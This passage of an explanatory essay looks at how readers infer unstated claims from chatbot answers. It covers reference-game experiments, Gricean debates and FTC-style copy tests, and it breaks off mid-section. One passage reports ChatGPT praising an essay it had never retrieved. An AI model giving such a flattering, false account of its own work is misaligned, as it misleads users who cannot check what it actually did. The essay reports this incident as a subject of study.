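In a typical critical round, participants saw a red square, a red circle and an object that was not red, and received the message "red". Taken literally, this fits both the square and the circle. But participants knew that the speaker had only four messages: "red", "green", "circle" and "triangle". A speaker who meant the circle could have sent the unambiguous "circle", while "red" was the only message that fit the square. A listener who thinks this through will choose the square, by the same kind of reasoning that leads from "some"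 to "not all".

Participants divided 100 points among the three objects according to how likely they thought it was that ChatGPT meant each one. Someone who took "red" literally would give 50 points each to the square and the circle. Eight of the 24 rounds worked this way, and the rest were controls.

The researchers gave participants a detailed cover story. They explained what ChatGPT was, showed a sample exchange about desserts in Paris, and said that ChatGPT 3.5 had played a written version of the game because it accepted only text. Participants first played three rounds as the speaker so that they understood the speaker's choices.

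The team compared its results with those of an earlier experiment, later published by Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025) in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*. In that experiment, about 40 people believed that another adult had sent the messages, and about 40 others believed that a four-year-old had. In the table, the target is the object that the reasoning points to, such as the red square. The last two columns give counts of the explanations that participants gave afterwards for one of their choices.

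| Supposed speaker | Average points for the target | Participants who reasoned from the unused message | Participants who guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 70.8 | 17 | 16 |
| ChatGPT | 60.4 | 11 | 20 |
| Four-year-old | 56.8 | 6 | 23 |

People drew the implicature less often from ChatGPT than from an adult, and the difference was statistically reliable. The difference between ChatGPT and the child in the critical rounds was also reliable, but less than four points.

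These averages combine people who drew the implicature with people who didn't. If, as a simplification, the first group gave the target all 100 points and everyone else gave it 50, the averages would mean that about 42% of people drew the implicature from the adult, 21% from ChatGPT and 14% from the child. The explanations give similar shares of 43%, 28% and 15%. The speaker's identity therefore seems mainly to have changed how many people drew the implicature. Those who did draw it were also less certain when they thought the speaker was ChatGPT.

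After the game, the researchers showed participants a round from the speaker's side and asked how ChatGPT would decide what to say. ChatGPT had to pick out a green triangle, and "green" was a clearer message than "triangle". Twenty-five of the 40 participants described a process of elimination that would lead it to the clearer message. The researchers then explained the reasoning and asked how likely it was that ChatGPT could reason this way. The average rating was 4.05 out of 5. These ratings were unrelated to how people had played, and most of those who gave ChatGPT a 5 had given the target few points in the game.

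### Why participants read ChatGPT's messages literally

The paper's title reflects one explanation, which is that people may think ChatGPT can choose the most helpful message without assuming that it will. Grice's reasoning requires the listener to assume both competence and cooperation. Mayn and colleagues support this explanation with a study by Peña and colleagues, in which people considered a partner's point of view more when the partner was human than when it was a computer. The difference disappeared when the researchers presented the computer as a collaborator with a shared goal.

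Another explanation is that the game was hard. Even in the adult group, 16 people guessed, and some of them had probably not noticed that the unused message mattered. Participants in the ChatGPT group who had not noticed this either could still rate ChatGPT highly after the researchers explained it. The 25 descriptions of elimination came before that explanation, but by then participants were looking at the game from the speaker's side, which makes the clearer message easier to see.

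The difficulty of the task could explain why people rated ChatGPT so highly after treating its messages so literally. It doesn't explain why the adult's messages fared better, because the task was the same. The authors suggest that people put more effort into working out what a fellow human intends. Mayn's doctoral dissertation, *The Dynamics of Pragmatics* (2026), draws a similar conclusion from a wider set of experiments. When listeners doubt that a speaker is competent or cooperative, they may be less willing to put in the effort a deeper interpretation requires.

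The comparison is fragile because the number of people who reasoned from the unused message differed by only six between the adult and ChatGPT groups. The researchers also recruited the groups for separate experiments, so differences between the samples may have contributed to that gap.

The game also differs greatly from reading a chatbot's answer. The speaker could choose from only four messages, and listeners saw all of them, whereas a chatbot can write anything and its readers must think of the alternatives themselves. ChatGPT had supposedly completed the task beforehand and never addressed the participants. Participants had little experience with ChatGPT, rating theirs 2.08 out of 5 on average, and they were thinking of ChatGPT 3.5, which far more capable systems have since replaced.

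Users today ask their own questions and get replies addressed to them, often from a product its makers present as an assistant. If the authors are right about cooperation, these users should read a chatbot's words more as they would read an adult's. Users who have caught a chatbot in careless errors could instead read its words less like an adult's. Mayn's dissertation reports that people quickly adapt their interpretations to a particular speaker during an interaction. The figure of 60.4 is therefore good evidence that beliefs about the speaker matter, but a poor estimate of how a regular user reads an answer today.

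### Speakers without intentions or reasoning

Experiments with cartoon animals also provide evidence that intention matters. Bohn and Frank (2025), in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, showed people an animal standing between two tables. One table held an unfamiliar object, and the other held an identical object and a different one. The animal turned to the table with two objects and asked for something by a made-up name, such as "dax". Participants usually chose the object that appeared only on that table, since an animal that wanted the other object could have turned to the table that held nothing else.

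In the clearest test, with 30 people, participants made this choice 80% of the time when the animal turned deliberately. In a second version, a tornado whirled the animal into the air and dropped it facing the same table, and participants made the choice 53% of the time, about what guessing would produce. In two milder versions, the animal turned because a bell rang or because another animal said hello. The inference was weaker in both, but not reliably so, perhaps because the animal still turns towards a sound on purpose.

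The tornado made the turn unintentional, but the animal still made its request deliberately. The closest parallel in a chatbot's answer may be an omission with a mechanical cause. If the café answer named two strengths and then broke off mid-sentence because the system had reached a length limit, the user would have little reason to conclude that the plan had no weaknesses. When an answer is complete and well organised, nothing in it suggests a mechanical cause, so the omission looks like a choice.

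Readers may also doubt whether a speaker chooses words carefully enough for the choice to mean anything. Mayn and colleagues represent this doubt by adding a weight, λ, to the Rational Speech Act model. It stands for the listener's confidence that the speaker picks the clearest message, as opposed to any message that happens to be true. In the example with the red square and the red circle:

- A speaker who means the square always sends "red", because no other message fits.
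- A speaker who means the circle sends "red" only if she is the careless kind, and then only half the time, because "circle" is also true. The probability is (1 − λ)/2.
- If the speaker is equally likely to mean either object, the listener's probability for the square is 1 / (1 + (1 − λ)/2), which simplifies to 2 / (3 − λ).

A listener with full confidence in the speaker (λ = 1) is certain that the speaker means the square. At λ = 0.5, the probability of the square is 0.80. The minimum, at λ = 0, is two thirds, because "red" is still twice as likely to come from a speaker who means the square. The averages for ChatGPT and the child were both below this minimum, so many participants cannot have been reasoning as the model assumes.

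Mayn, Duff and colleagues (2025), in *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages*, tested this minimum directly. They told participants that the speaker was a simple computer program called "basic message picker", which chose at random among the true messages. Most of the 79 people in the analysis split their points evenly between the two matching objects. In the first part of the experiment, only one person consistently gave the target about two thirds of the points. The researchers then asked some participants to list every true message for each object. These participants did so accurately, but made no better use of the messages when dividing their points. A few people thought the program had chosen sensibly, despite being told that it chose at random.

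When people think that nobody is choosing the words, most stop asking what the speaker could have said instead, even when the answer would be informative. A user who regards a chatbot as a machine for producing likely words may therefore read "Some new cafés make a profit in their first year" and miss the hint that most do not. This distrust would remove a reason for caution. It would do less to correct the belief that opening a café is a sound plan, because a user can form that belief without reasoning about the writer's choices.

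Few studies have looked at how people understand what machines write, so researchers know more about how people talk to them. Wu and Cai (2026) reviewed how a speaker's identity affects comprehension in *Speaker effects in language comprehension*. They found that people simplify their language for artificial agents and are less polite to them. People also reuse an artificial agent's words more than a person's, especially if the system seems basic.

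One exception is an experiment by Rao and colleagues that recorded brain responses to faulty sentences. Participants responded less strongly to errors of meaning and more strongly to errors of grammar when they believed that a language model, rather than a person, had produced the sentences. This would be expected if people thought language models were fluent but prone to nonsense. In another study the review describes, by Yin and colleagues, AI-written messages made people feel more "heard" than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when told that a message came from an AI. Both studies show that the supposed author affects how people respond to a text, though neither measured implicatures. Wu and Cai treat it as an open question whether findings about human speakers carry over to AI.

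### What readers infer from length and fluency

The café answer judges the plan, which implies that the system has examined it. In June 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which a similar implied claim was false. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe how she sent ChatGPT a link to one of her essays and ChatGPT called it "a stunning piece". ChatGPT had not retrieved the essay. She became suspicious only later, when its comments on another piece left out details she expected it to mention.

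Users who can't check whether a system has done the work may judge by the form of its answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and his colleagues studied how well people's confidence in an answer matches its reliability. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence, which researchers can measure from the probabilities it assigns. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In its announcement of the study, UC Irvine (2025) summarises the main result as people generally overestimating the accuracy of what language models write.

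Longer explanations contributed to this by making people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. The wording also mattered. Steyvers and his colleagues kept only the ratings from their second experiment in which the style of the explanation matched the model's confidence. Both gaps were then narrower for all three language models than with the models' ordinary explanations, although people's confidence was generally still less well calibrated than the models' own. This suggests that readers respond to expressions of doubt when an answer contains them.

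A smaller piece of evidence concerns fluency, the ease with which a reader takes in a text. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) reports that users who had no information about a text's sources gave fluent but invented text an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .43), which does not prove that readers saw the two as equal but gives no sign that they trusted the true text more.

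Theories of signalling suggest why the form of an answer might mislead. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) explains that a signal is more credible when sending it takes time or effort, or puts the sender's reputation at risk. A long, well-organised letter from an adviser is some evidence that the adviser spent time on the case. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) shows how AI can break this link among human writers. On an online job platform, applicants who put in more effort used to write stronger proposals. Among those who used the platform's AI writing tool, applicants who put in more effort tended to submit weaker proposals, although at every level of effort, proposals written with the tool were stronger on average than those written without it. Employers could no longer treat a good proposal as evidence that the applicant had worked on it.

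*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) applies the same idea to chatbots in its hypothesis of "honest non-signals". A chatbot's fluency and helpfulness are honest in the sense that they are genuine, but producing them takes the system almost no effort, so they don't carry the information they would in a person. According to the hypothesis, this lets an answer bypass "epistemic vigilance", Dan Sperber and his colleagues' term for how people check what others tell them for reasons to doubt it. The paper also speculates that more sophisticated thinkers may be more vulnerable.

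The findings on length and fluency are consistent with this hypothesis but do not confirm it. People may, for example, trust a longer explanation because it appears to contain more reasons, without considering how much effort it took. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter could give two groups the same long explanation and tell only one group that the system produced it in a second. If readers treat length as a sign of effort, that group should be less confident than the other.

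### Whether a chatbot can implicate anything

Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot's answer can have implicatures at all, or whether readers merely draw inferences from it. Connolly, in *Conversations with Chatbots*, sets out the difficulty using Grice's conditions. A speaker who says one thing implicates another only if three things are true:

1. The audience presumes that the speaker is following the maxims.
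2. To maintain that presumption, the audience has to suppose that the speaker believes the unstated claim.
3. The speaker believes or knows that the audience can work this out.

The user who reads the café answer can presume that the chatbot is being cooperative and suppose that it thinks the plan is sound. But for the answer to implicate this in Grice's sense, the chatbot must also believe something about the user. Connolly argues that nothing in the design of language models, which calculate what text is likely to come next, justifies crediting them with beliefs, intentions or knowledge. If so, the user who concludes that the plan is sound has inferred something that the chatbot did not implicate.

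The difficulty also affects what users say to chatbots. Connolly told a chatbot that he was delighted when a film's credits rolled, and it replied as if it had understood that he disliked the film. Yet a chatbot without beliefs can't presume anything about him. On a strict reading of Grice, he therefore implicated nothing, although he would have if he had said the same words to a friend.

Connolly describes two possible solutions without fully defending either. The first is that chatbots have something that works like belief or intention, and that requiring the human version is needlessly human-centred. Defenders of this view still have to explain what these states are and how a machine comes to have them. The second is that people don't really converse with chatbots, whose output is a meaningless imitation of language. Connolly objects to this with the case of a novelist who writes some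 chapters herself and has a language model draft the others from her plot. If the model's text means nothing, her readers alternate between chapters that have meaning and chapters that only seem to.

Stone and Stojnić argue that a chatbot's sentences can be meaningful, and true or false, whether or not the chatbot has a mind. They are responding to a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender and colleagues wrote that when one side of an exchange does not mean anything, "the comprehension of the implicit meaning is an illusion". Stone and Stojnić imagine a doctor who writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but sends it to a nurse by mistake. The nurse carries out a test at four and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, although he never intended to give them. The sentence has a public meaning that doesn't depend on what he had in mind.

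This supports the claim that the café answer has literal content, but it does not show that the answer has implicatures. Grice's implicatures depend on what the speaker means, and Stone and Stojnić deliberately set aside whether a chatbot means anything by its words.

It is less clear whether a chatbot can presuppose things. On an influential view that Stone and Stojnić attribute to Robert Stalnaker, speakers rather than sentences presuppose things, by acting as if they take a claim for granted and expect their audience to recognise this. On that view, a chatbot without such attitudes presupposes nothing when it writes "When you hand in your notice". But if the presupposition that the user will resign is part of the conventional meaning of the "when" clause, the sentence carries it regardless of who or what wrote it.

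Readers' beliefs change whichever side is right. A user who resigns because the café answer seemed to approve the plan holds the same false belief and loses the same salary whether the answer implicated that the plan was sound or the user merely inferred it. In the reference game, people interpreted messages differently depending on who they thought had sent them, even though the story about ChatGPT was only a cover. A chatbot's lack of intentions should therefore affect what users infer only if they believe it has none and keep that in mind while they read.

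The dispute matters more for deciding who is responsible. A person who implies something false can be blamed for misleading the listener. If a chatbot can't imply anything, the blame has to fall on someone else or on no one. The designers are the obvious candidates, but Stone and Stojnić point out that designers are in a different position from bank staff who write a form letter. The staff decide what the letter tells each customer, whereas a chatbot's designers never chose to tell this user that the plan was sound.

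## Testing what readers take from an answer

Evidence that an answer misleads has to come from people who have read it. Advertising regulators have faced the same problem for decades, because an advertisement can contain only true sentences and still leave buyers with a false belief. Their main tool is the copy test, in which researchers show people an advertisement and ask what it claimed. To test a chatbot's answer this way, an analyst lists the claims it might convey, writes questions about them, chooses a control version, recruits readers, scores their replies and interprets the result.

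### Implied claims in advertising law

Under its policy statement on deception, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983) considers an advertisement deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and to affect what they buy or do. The Commission judges the net impression, meaning the overall conclusion an advertisement leaves, rather than each sentence separately. Accurate text may not make up for a false headline, for example, because reasonable people may read only the headline.

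Sellers are not liable for every misreading. The FTC quotes an earlier decision that allows the name "Danish pastry" even if a few people believe that all such pastry comes from Denmark. But if an advertisement conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. By this standard, if many users read "some new cafés" as encouragement, the café answer would not be excused because others read it as a warning.

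Most cases never involve a copy test. According to the FTC's *Building a Record on Advertising Meaning and Substantiation* (2002), staff usually rely on "facial analysis", which means examining the whole advertisement and arguing from its words and pictures what it conveys. An analyst who applies Grice's maxims does much the same. Facial analysis is enough when an implied claim is almost explicit. When the meaning is less certain, the Commission turns to outside evidence, such as marketing plans, expert testimony and copy tests, and considers copy tests the strongest.

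A copy test can help settle a dispute over what claim readers take from an advertisement. *Advertising Research Issues From FTC Versus Stouffer Foods Corporation* (Andrews and Maronick, 1995) describes one such case. Stouffer, a food company, advertised its Lean Cuisine frozen meals as having "always less than 1 gram of sodium per entree". The FTC alleged that this conveyed a false claim that the meals were low in sodium, and Stouffer replied that the advertisements claimed only a reduced amount. In the FTC's copy test, between 43% and 60% of respondents said in their own words that the meals were low in sodium, while only 5% to 14% said that the sodium was "less", "lower" or "reduced". The judge and then the Commission found against Stouffer.

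### Listing the candidate claims

Researchers can ask a specific question only about a claim that someone has already thought of. They can find some of these claims by showing the answer to a small group of readers and asking what they understood from it. But readers may not mention what they take for granted, such as that the user will resign.

A language model can also list the claims that a text implies. In *Natural Language Decompositions of Implicit Content Enable Better Text Representations*, Hoyle, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) gave a model a few worked examples and asked it to list a text's explicit and implicit claims in short, simple sentences. From "Build the wall!", such a method might produce "Illegal immigration should be stopped." Eighty crowdworkers then judged claims that the model had generated from a sample of tweets, arguments, public comments and other short texts, and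 rated between 85% and 93% of them, depending on the type, as at least "probably" reasonable. The implicit claims added new information 40% of the time, compared with 7% for the explicit ones.

These ratings support using a model to suggest candidate claims, but not to decide which claims readers draw. The crowdworkers judged whether a claim was reasonable after seeing it, and did not report what they had concluded beforehand. More than half of the supposedly implicit claims also added nothing to the text, so an analyst would have to sort the model's list.

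Claim extractors, which researchers build for fact-checking, seem an obvious third source. One of these is Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, designed for long answers from language models. It takes a question and its answer and works in four stages:

1. It splits the answer into sentences and supplies each with some of the surrounding text.
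2. A language model selects the sentences that contain something verifiable. If a sentence mixes fact with opinion, the model rewrites it to keep only the fact.
3. The model looks for ambiguity, such as an unclear "they" or a sentence with two possible structures. It resolves the ambiguity only if readers would probably agree on the meaning in context, and otherwise discards the sentence.
4. The model breaks what remains into claims that make sense on their own. It puts any context it has inferred in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

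Applying these rules to the café answer would probably yield the claim that some new cafés make a profit in their first year, and perhaps a claim about the location. The advice on unused leave is an instruction, so it would yield nothing. The rules would not extract the claim that the café plan has no serious flaw. Metropolitansky and Larson require the source text to entail every extracted claim, and the café answer could be true even if the plan leaves out the rent.

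Requiring extracted claims to be entailed by the text makes sense for fact-checking, because a checker should not attribute claims to a writer on weak grounds. But this excludes most unstated claims, so an answer could pass a check of every extracted claim and still mislead. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, raise a related problem with labels that mark an answer simply as "supported" or "unsupported" by its sources. If a user asks whether a company is doing well, the answer depends on what counts as doing well, and a "supported" label doesn't show which standard the system used. They propose a more detailed set of labels but have not yet tested it on readers. Grice's implicatures could supply a category for this set.

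The best list for a reader study therefore combines readers' own reports, a model's suggestions and the analyst's reasoning. Researchers can still check whether participants read the answer by asking about the claims the extractor finds.

### Writing the questions

Copy tests start with open questions and gradually narrow to closed ones. For the café answer, the first might be "What did the answer tell you?" and the next "What, if anything, did it say or suggest about problems with the plan?" Only then would participants choose from a list:

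- The answer says or suggests that the plan has a serious flaw.
- The answer says or suggests that the plan has no serious flaw.
- It does neither.
- I don't know.

Asking open questions before closed ones matters because a closed question can suggest an idea readers had not considered. A participant who had never thought about flaws may see them listed, notice that the answer mentions none, and only then conclude that there are none. In the Stouffer case, the judge gave less weight to the company's copy test partly because it did not ask open questions before the closed ones. But open questions alone can miss claims that readers inferred but did not write down, and the FTC notes that copy tests without closed questions can be less useful.

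Researchers should vary the order of the options and first test the questions on a few people to find any that are leading or unclear. They should also ask about a plausible claim that the answer does not convey, such as that the café will need a licence for outdoor tables. Participants who say the answer made this claim are probably guessing or agreeing with whatever they read, which survey researchers call yea-saying.

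Participants should answer the test questions immediately after reading the AI's answer. For advertisements, the FTC gives more weight to immediate tests than to those given 24 to 72 hours later, which mainly measure how memorable the advertisement is. What people later remember an AI's answer saying is a separate question.

### Choosing a control

Some participants would say that the answer called the plan sound whatever it contained. They may be guessing, or they may already think the plan is good and assume that the answer agreed. To estimate how many do this, researchers show a separate group a control version, which keeps the topic, length and tone but removes the wording under suspicion. A control for the café answer might read:

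"Your plan describes a concept and a location. Some new cafés make a profit in their first year. Ask your employer about unused leave."

The control version has no praise and does not treat the resignation as settled. It also mentions no weaknesses, so a few readers may infer that there are none. Subtracting the control result would then slightly underestimate what the original conveys.

Some copy tests have a control group that sees nothing. Pechmann and Andrews (2010) describe a design for anti-drug advertisements in which one group sees the advertisement twice, the other does not see it, and both report their beliefs about drugs. This design works for measuring beliefs, but not for asking what an answer claimed, because the control group would not have read the answer.

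### Recruiting readers

Participants should resemble the people who would normally read the text. For the Stouffer test, the FTC recruited women aged 25 to 54 who did most of their household's food shopping and had recently bought a frozen meal. Stouffer objected that the sample left out men, younger and older women, and people on medically supervised diets. The judge accepted it because these women were the main target of the advertisements and there was no evidence that the others would have answered differently. The FTC does not require random sampling and accepts interviews with shoppers in malls.

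Researchers testing the café answer should recruit people who might ask a chatbot about starting a business. They should tell participants that an AI system wrote the answer, because people in the reference game interpreted the same messages differently when they thought ChatGPT had sent them. Participants would still be reading a reply to someone else's question about someone else's job, and this difference from normal use is hard to remove. A user with a salary at stake might read more carefully or more hopefully.

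Interviewers can also influence replies, so it helps if they don't know what the sponsor hopes to find. The FTC commissioned a copy test of window advertisements that promised savings of "up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills. Each of the 360 participants saw one of three versions, and neither they nor the interviewers knew who the sponsor was.

### Scoring the replies

Researchers need to code the replies to the open questions by sorting them into categories such as "says the plan is good" and "mentions a risk". At least two people should do this without knowing which version each participant read. Researchers should also keep the original replies, because the FTC has rejected evidence from open questions when a party did not put the replies on record or coded them badly.

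Coders need practice even to make simple distinctions. To evaluate Claimify, three coders marked whether sentences in chatbot answers contained a factual claim. Their agreement rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final round, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The closed questions are easier to score. In an invented test, 200 people read the café answer and another 200 read the control. Ninety-two people in the first group (46%) choose the option that the plan has no serious flaw, compared with 24 in the second (12%). The difference is 34 percentage points. Its standard error, which indicates how much the difference would vary by chance from one sample to another, is:

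√(0.46 × 0.54 / 200 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 200) ≈ 0.042

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from about 26 to 42 points. Smaller groups give a wider interval. In a study of health claims in food advertising, the FTC assigned 60 people to each of 29 advertisements. With groups of that size, the café percentages would give an interval of about 19 to 49 points.

### How a bad question or control changes the result

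Suppose the researchers had instead asked a leading question, such as "The answer shows that the plan has no serious flaw, doesn't it?" If half of the people in each group who would not otherwise have agreed do so because of this wording, the figure for the café answer rises from 46% to 73% and the control figure rises from 12% to 56%. The difference then falls from 34 points to 17. In general, if a share *y* of those people agree because of the wording, the difference shrinks to 1 − *y* times its original size. A researcher without a control would report that 73% of readers inferred the claim, although 27 of those 73 points came from the wording of the question.

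A poor control can make the measured effect too small or too large. If the control still says that the plan has "a clear concept", it will convey some of the same reassurance, and subtracting its result will hide part of the effect. If it states that the plan leaves out the rent, almost nobody will say that it called the plan sound, even people who would have said so after a neutral version because they guessed or relied on their own opinion. The control then no longer measures those tendencies, and the difference is too large. The table shows invented results for 200 readers per version.

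| Question and control | Café answer | Control | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced question, neutral control | 46% | 12% | 34 (26 to 42) |
| Leading question, neutral control | 73% | 56% | 17 (8 to 26) |
| Balanced question, control that still praises the plan | 46% | 30% | 16 (7 to 25) |
| Balanced question, control that names a flaw | 46% | 3% | 43 (36 to 50) |

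### Interpreting the difference

With a balanced question and a neutral control, the 34-point difference estimates how much the café answer's wording increased the share of readers who thought the answer called the plan sound. It does not measure how many readers believed the plan was sound, so researchers who want to measure belief should also ask readers how likely the plan is to have a serious flaw.

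The test can't show whether the claim is false either. In FTC cases, staff must prove separately that the claim is false or that the advertiser had no reasonable basis for it. The second option would apply to the café answer if the system had never seen the plan.

Testing several claims at once increases the risk of a false alarm. If the answer conveyed none of five candidate claims and the five results were independent, at least one 95% interval would still exclude zero about 23% of the time. Researchers can reduce this risk by naming the main claim in advance or by repeating the test.

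The FTC can still give some weight to a flawed copy test, depending on how serious the flaws are. A harder problem for chatbots is that they write a new answer for each user, while an advertiser may show millions of people the same text. The FTC warned in its food study that small changes in a claim's wording or placement could greatly affect how people interpreted it. A result for one café answer may therefore not apply to the next, so researchers would need to test many answers of the same kind. In 2002, the FTC put the cost of a copy test for common consumer products at $20,000 to $50,000, excluding survey design.

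### Language models as stand-in readers

Researchers could cheaply use a language model to label what each of thousands of answers conveys. This would be useful only if the labels matched people's own reports, and in recent comparisons they often did not.

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) took everyday questions such as "Don't you feel cold?", placed each in several situations and offered five interpretations. It kept 819 items on which at least four of five people agreed. On 400 harder items, the best model, OpenAI's o3, chose the most popular human interpretation 67% of the time, while individual people chose it 88% of the time on average. The paper's introduction gives different figures for the hard items, with GPT-4o as the best model at 76% and people at 89%. Both sets of figures exaggerate the typical gap between people and models, because the researchers chose many of the hard items for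 disagreement between the two. On all the items, GPT-4o scored 82%.

The models made two recurring errors. The first was reading malice into remarks where people did not. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." The second was giving too much weight to a detail. In another item, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks for the volume to be turned down. People took this as a simple request, but a model interpreted it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music.

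Either error could distort a test of the café answer. A model that tends to infer hidden criticism might read the two strengths as faint praise, as Grice's committee read the teacher's letter, and report a warning that most users would not notice. Arai and Ren reduced such errors in small models by prompting them to interpret statements charitably or cautiously, or to reason step by step about the speaker's intent. The prompts made little difference to larger models.

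In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise implicatures and revise them when a speaker takes them back. Their 271 items came from several sources, and five people rated each one. The table shows how often people recognised the implicature in each kind of item, and how often the best model for that kind did.

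| Kind of item | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" in telephone conversations, implying "not all" | 100% | 100% |
| Causal links implied in newspaper articles | 90% | 94% |
| Constructed two-turn dialogues | 91% | 81% |
| Other implicatures in real telephone conversations | 78% | 60% |

The perfect score for "some" is less impressive than it looks because two models also got every one of these items right without seeing the conversation. They had probably learned that "not all" is usually the correct answer. Such a model might output "not most" for the café answer even when the user only wants to know whether a first-year profit is possible.

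The models had more trouble with cancellation in real conversations. For example, a speaker says, "We're close to the golf course", which suggests that the family plays golf, and later adds that the house is taking up their time. In 72% of such items, people recognised the implied claim and then found it less likely after the later remark. The best model did both in 40%. An analyst who adds a warning to an answer therefore can't rely on a model to report whether the warning has removed an unstated claim.

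*Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs* (Kang, 2026) reports closer agreement between people and models. Twenty people and two small commercial models chose between two interpretations of the same short texts. People chose the intended one 92% of the time, and the models were about as accurate. But the models' prompt explained what an implicature was, and choosing between two options is much easier than working out what a long answer implies.

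These studies also differ from a copy test in that they count how often a model picks the interpretation that most people chose or that the researchers intended, rather than estimating what share of readers infer a claim. A model could agree with the majority on every item and still fail to predict whether that share is 55% or 90%. Arai and Ren discarded the items on which people disagreed, where the share matters most. Running the same model 200 times would not solve this, because its replies don't vary for the same reasons that 200 people's do.

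A chatbot that can recognise a misleading answer may still write one. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) compared 14 models as "listeners", which judge a response, and as "speakers", which produce one, using tests of presuppositions and deductive reasoning, not implicatures. Many of the models did better as listeners. In one set of prompts that took a false claim for granted, the small model Mistral-7B rejected the claim in only 2% of its own answers. When it judged whether answers had accepted the claim, it agreed with human annotators a little over 30% of the time. Some larger models did equally well in both roles or better as speakers, depending on the task, so success in one role is poor evidence of success in the other.

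For now, models are better suited to suggesting candidate claims and choosing which answers to test on people. Analysts who use models to screen answers should regularly compare the models' reports with human results, especially after switching to a newer model. Models can also score whether an answer is one-sided, but that score describes the text, not what readers conclude from it.

### Evidence from chatbot answers

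The studies by Hoyle, Arai, Spinoso-Di Piano, Kang and their colleagues collected human judgements, but none showed people a chatbot's answer and asked them what the chatbot had claimed. Steyvers and his colleagues did show people answers from language models, but measured how confident people were that the answers were correct.

The human labels that Sieker and Zarrieß used come closer to measuring what users infer. In two earlier German studies, annotators read models' replies to political prompts that contained a false presupposition, and marked whether each reply accepted it, rejected it or left the matter unclear. The replies often accepted it. The annotators judged actual AI answers and were often looking for something unstated. But they worked from guidelines and knew which claim to look for, like participants who get only the closed question. Their labels show how a careful judge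 classifies an answer, not what a user would take from it unprompted.

A copy test of chatbot answers would fill this gap with existing methods. It could start with a few common types of answer, such as praise without criticism or a list of minor risks, and test several examples of each against a neutral control. Replies to the open questions would also show whether readers infer claims that neither the analyst nor the model had listed.

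## What readers later remember as having been said

A copy test measures what readers take from an answer right after reading it, but users may act on an answer days later. By then they may have forgotten the wording they would need to tell what the answer stated from what they inferred. A user who read the café answer on Monday could sincerely tell a friend on Friday that the chatbot had called the plan sound, when it had said only that the plan had a clear concept and a busy location.

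Most evidence about this kind of error comes from sentences and stories that experimenters wrote. The chatbot experiments described below tested a related error, in which people remember a false detail that the chatbot stated outright.

### Verbatim and gist memory

Psychologists distinguish verbatim memory, which holds the exact words, from gist memory, which holds the meaning a reader built from them. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people form both at the same time and can draw on either later. Gist combines the text with what the reader already knows, so it can include things the text never stated. A reader who still has the verbatim memory can use it to reject these additions.

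The psychologist Jacqueline Sachs showed in 1967 how quickly people forget a sentence's exact wording. *Context Breeds False Memories for Indeterminate Sentences* (Riven and de Almeida, 2021) illustrates her method with the sentence "The founding fathers considered owning slaves to be immoral". After up to 27 seconds of further text, people often accepted a reworded sentence with the same meaning, such as "Owning slaves was considered to be immoral by the founding fathers". They did not accept a version in which the founding fathers did *not* consider it immoral.

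Riven and de Almeida tested reworded sentences that, unlike Sachs's, added to the original meaning. They played 24 short stories to 72 students. One story contained the words "Lisa began the book" and suggested, without saying so, that Lisa was reading it. At some point the story stopped, and the students judged whether a sentence on the screen matched, word for word, something they had just heard. The sentence was "Lisa began the book", "Lisa began reading the book" or "Lisa began writing the book".

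When tested immediately, participants were at least 94% accurate. After another 25 seconds of the story, they accepted "began reading" and the original sentence about equally often, roughly half the time, and with similar confidence. They still rejected "began writing" about nine times in ten, according to the researchers' statistical model. They had therefore started accepting only the sentence that fitted what they had inferred, not just any similar one.

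Participants also took about half a second longer to judge "began reading" than to judge the original, after the researchers adjusted for differences between the sentences. Riven and de Almeida think that people had stored both the original meaning and the inferred one, and that the two were still competing.

In some experiments, people recognised an inference more readily than the sentence they had heard. Riven and de Almeida describe one in which participants heard about a boy who "was pounding a nail", with no mention of a hammer. Participants later accepted a sentence in which he used a hammer more often than they accepted the original.

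People can remember exact wording for longer than half a minute. They can retain the wording of a personal or emotionally charged remark for minutes or hours, and listeners to a connected story have recognised its original sentences at better than chance after six days. A user who asks whether to quit a job may therefore remember the wording of a chatbot's reply better than Sachs's participants remembered the wording of a passage about history.

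### Remembering an implication as a statement

The psychologist William Brewer developed a more direct test of memory for implications, using sentences such as "The karate champion hit the cinder block". Many people later remember this sentence as saying that the champion *broke* the block. The sentence only implies this, since a writer could add "but did not break it" without contradicting it.

*Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences* (Maraver, Lapa and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments with 60 Portuguese sentences about everyday actions. Participants saw each sentence for 4.5 seconds, followed by either a blank screen or a simple sum for five seconds. After looking for differences between pictures for five minutes, they saw the sentences again with the key word missing ("The karate champion ____ the cinder block") and filled the gap.

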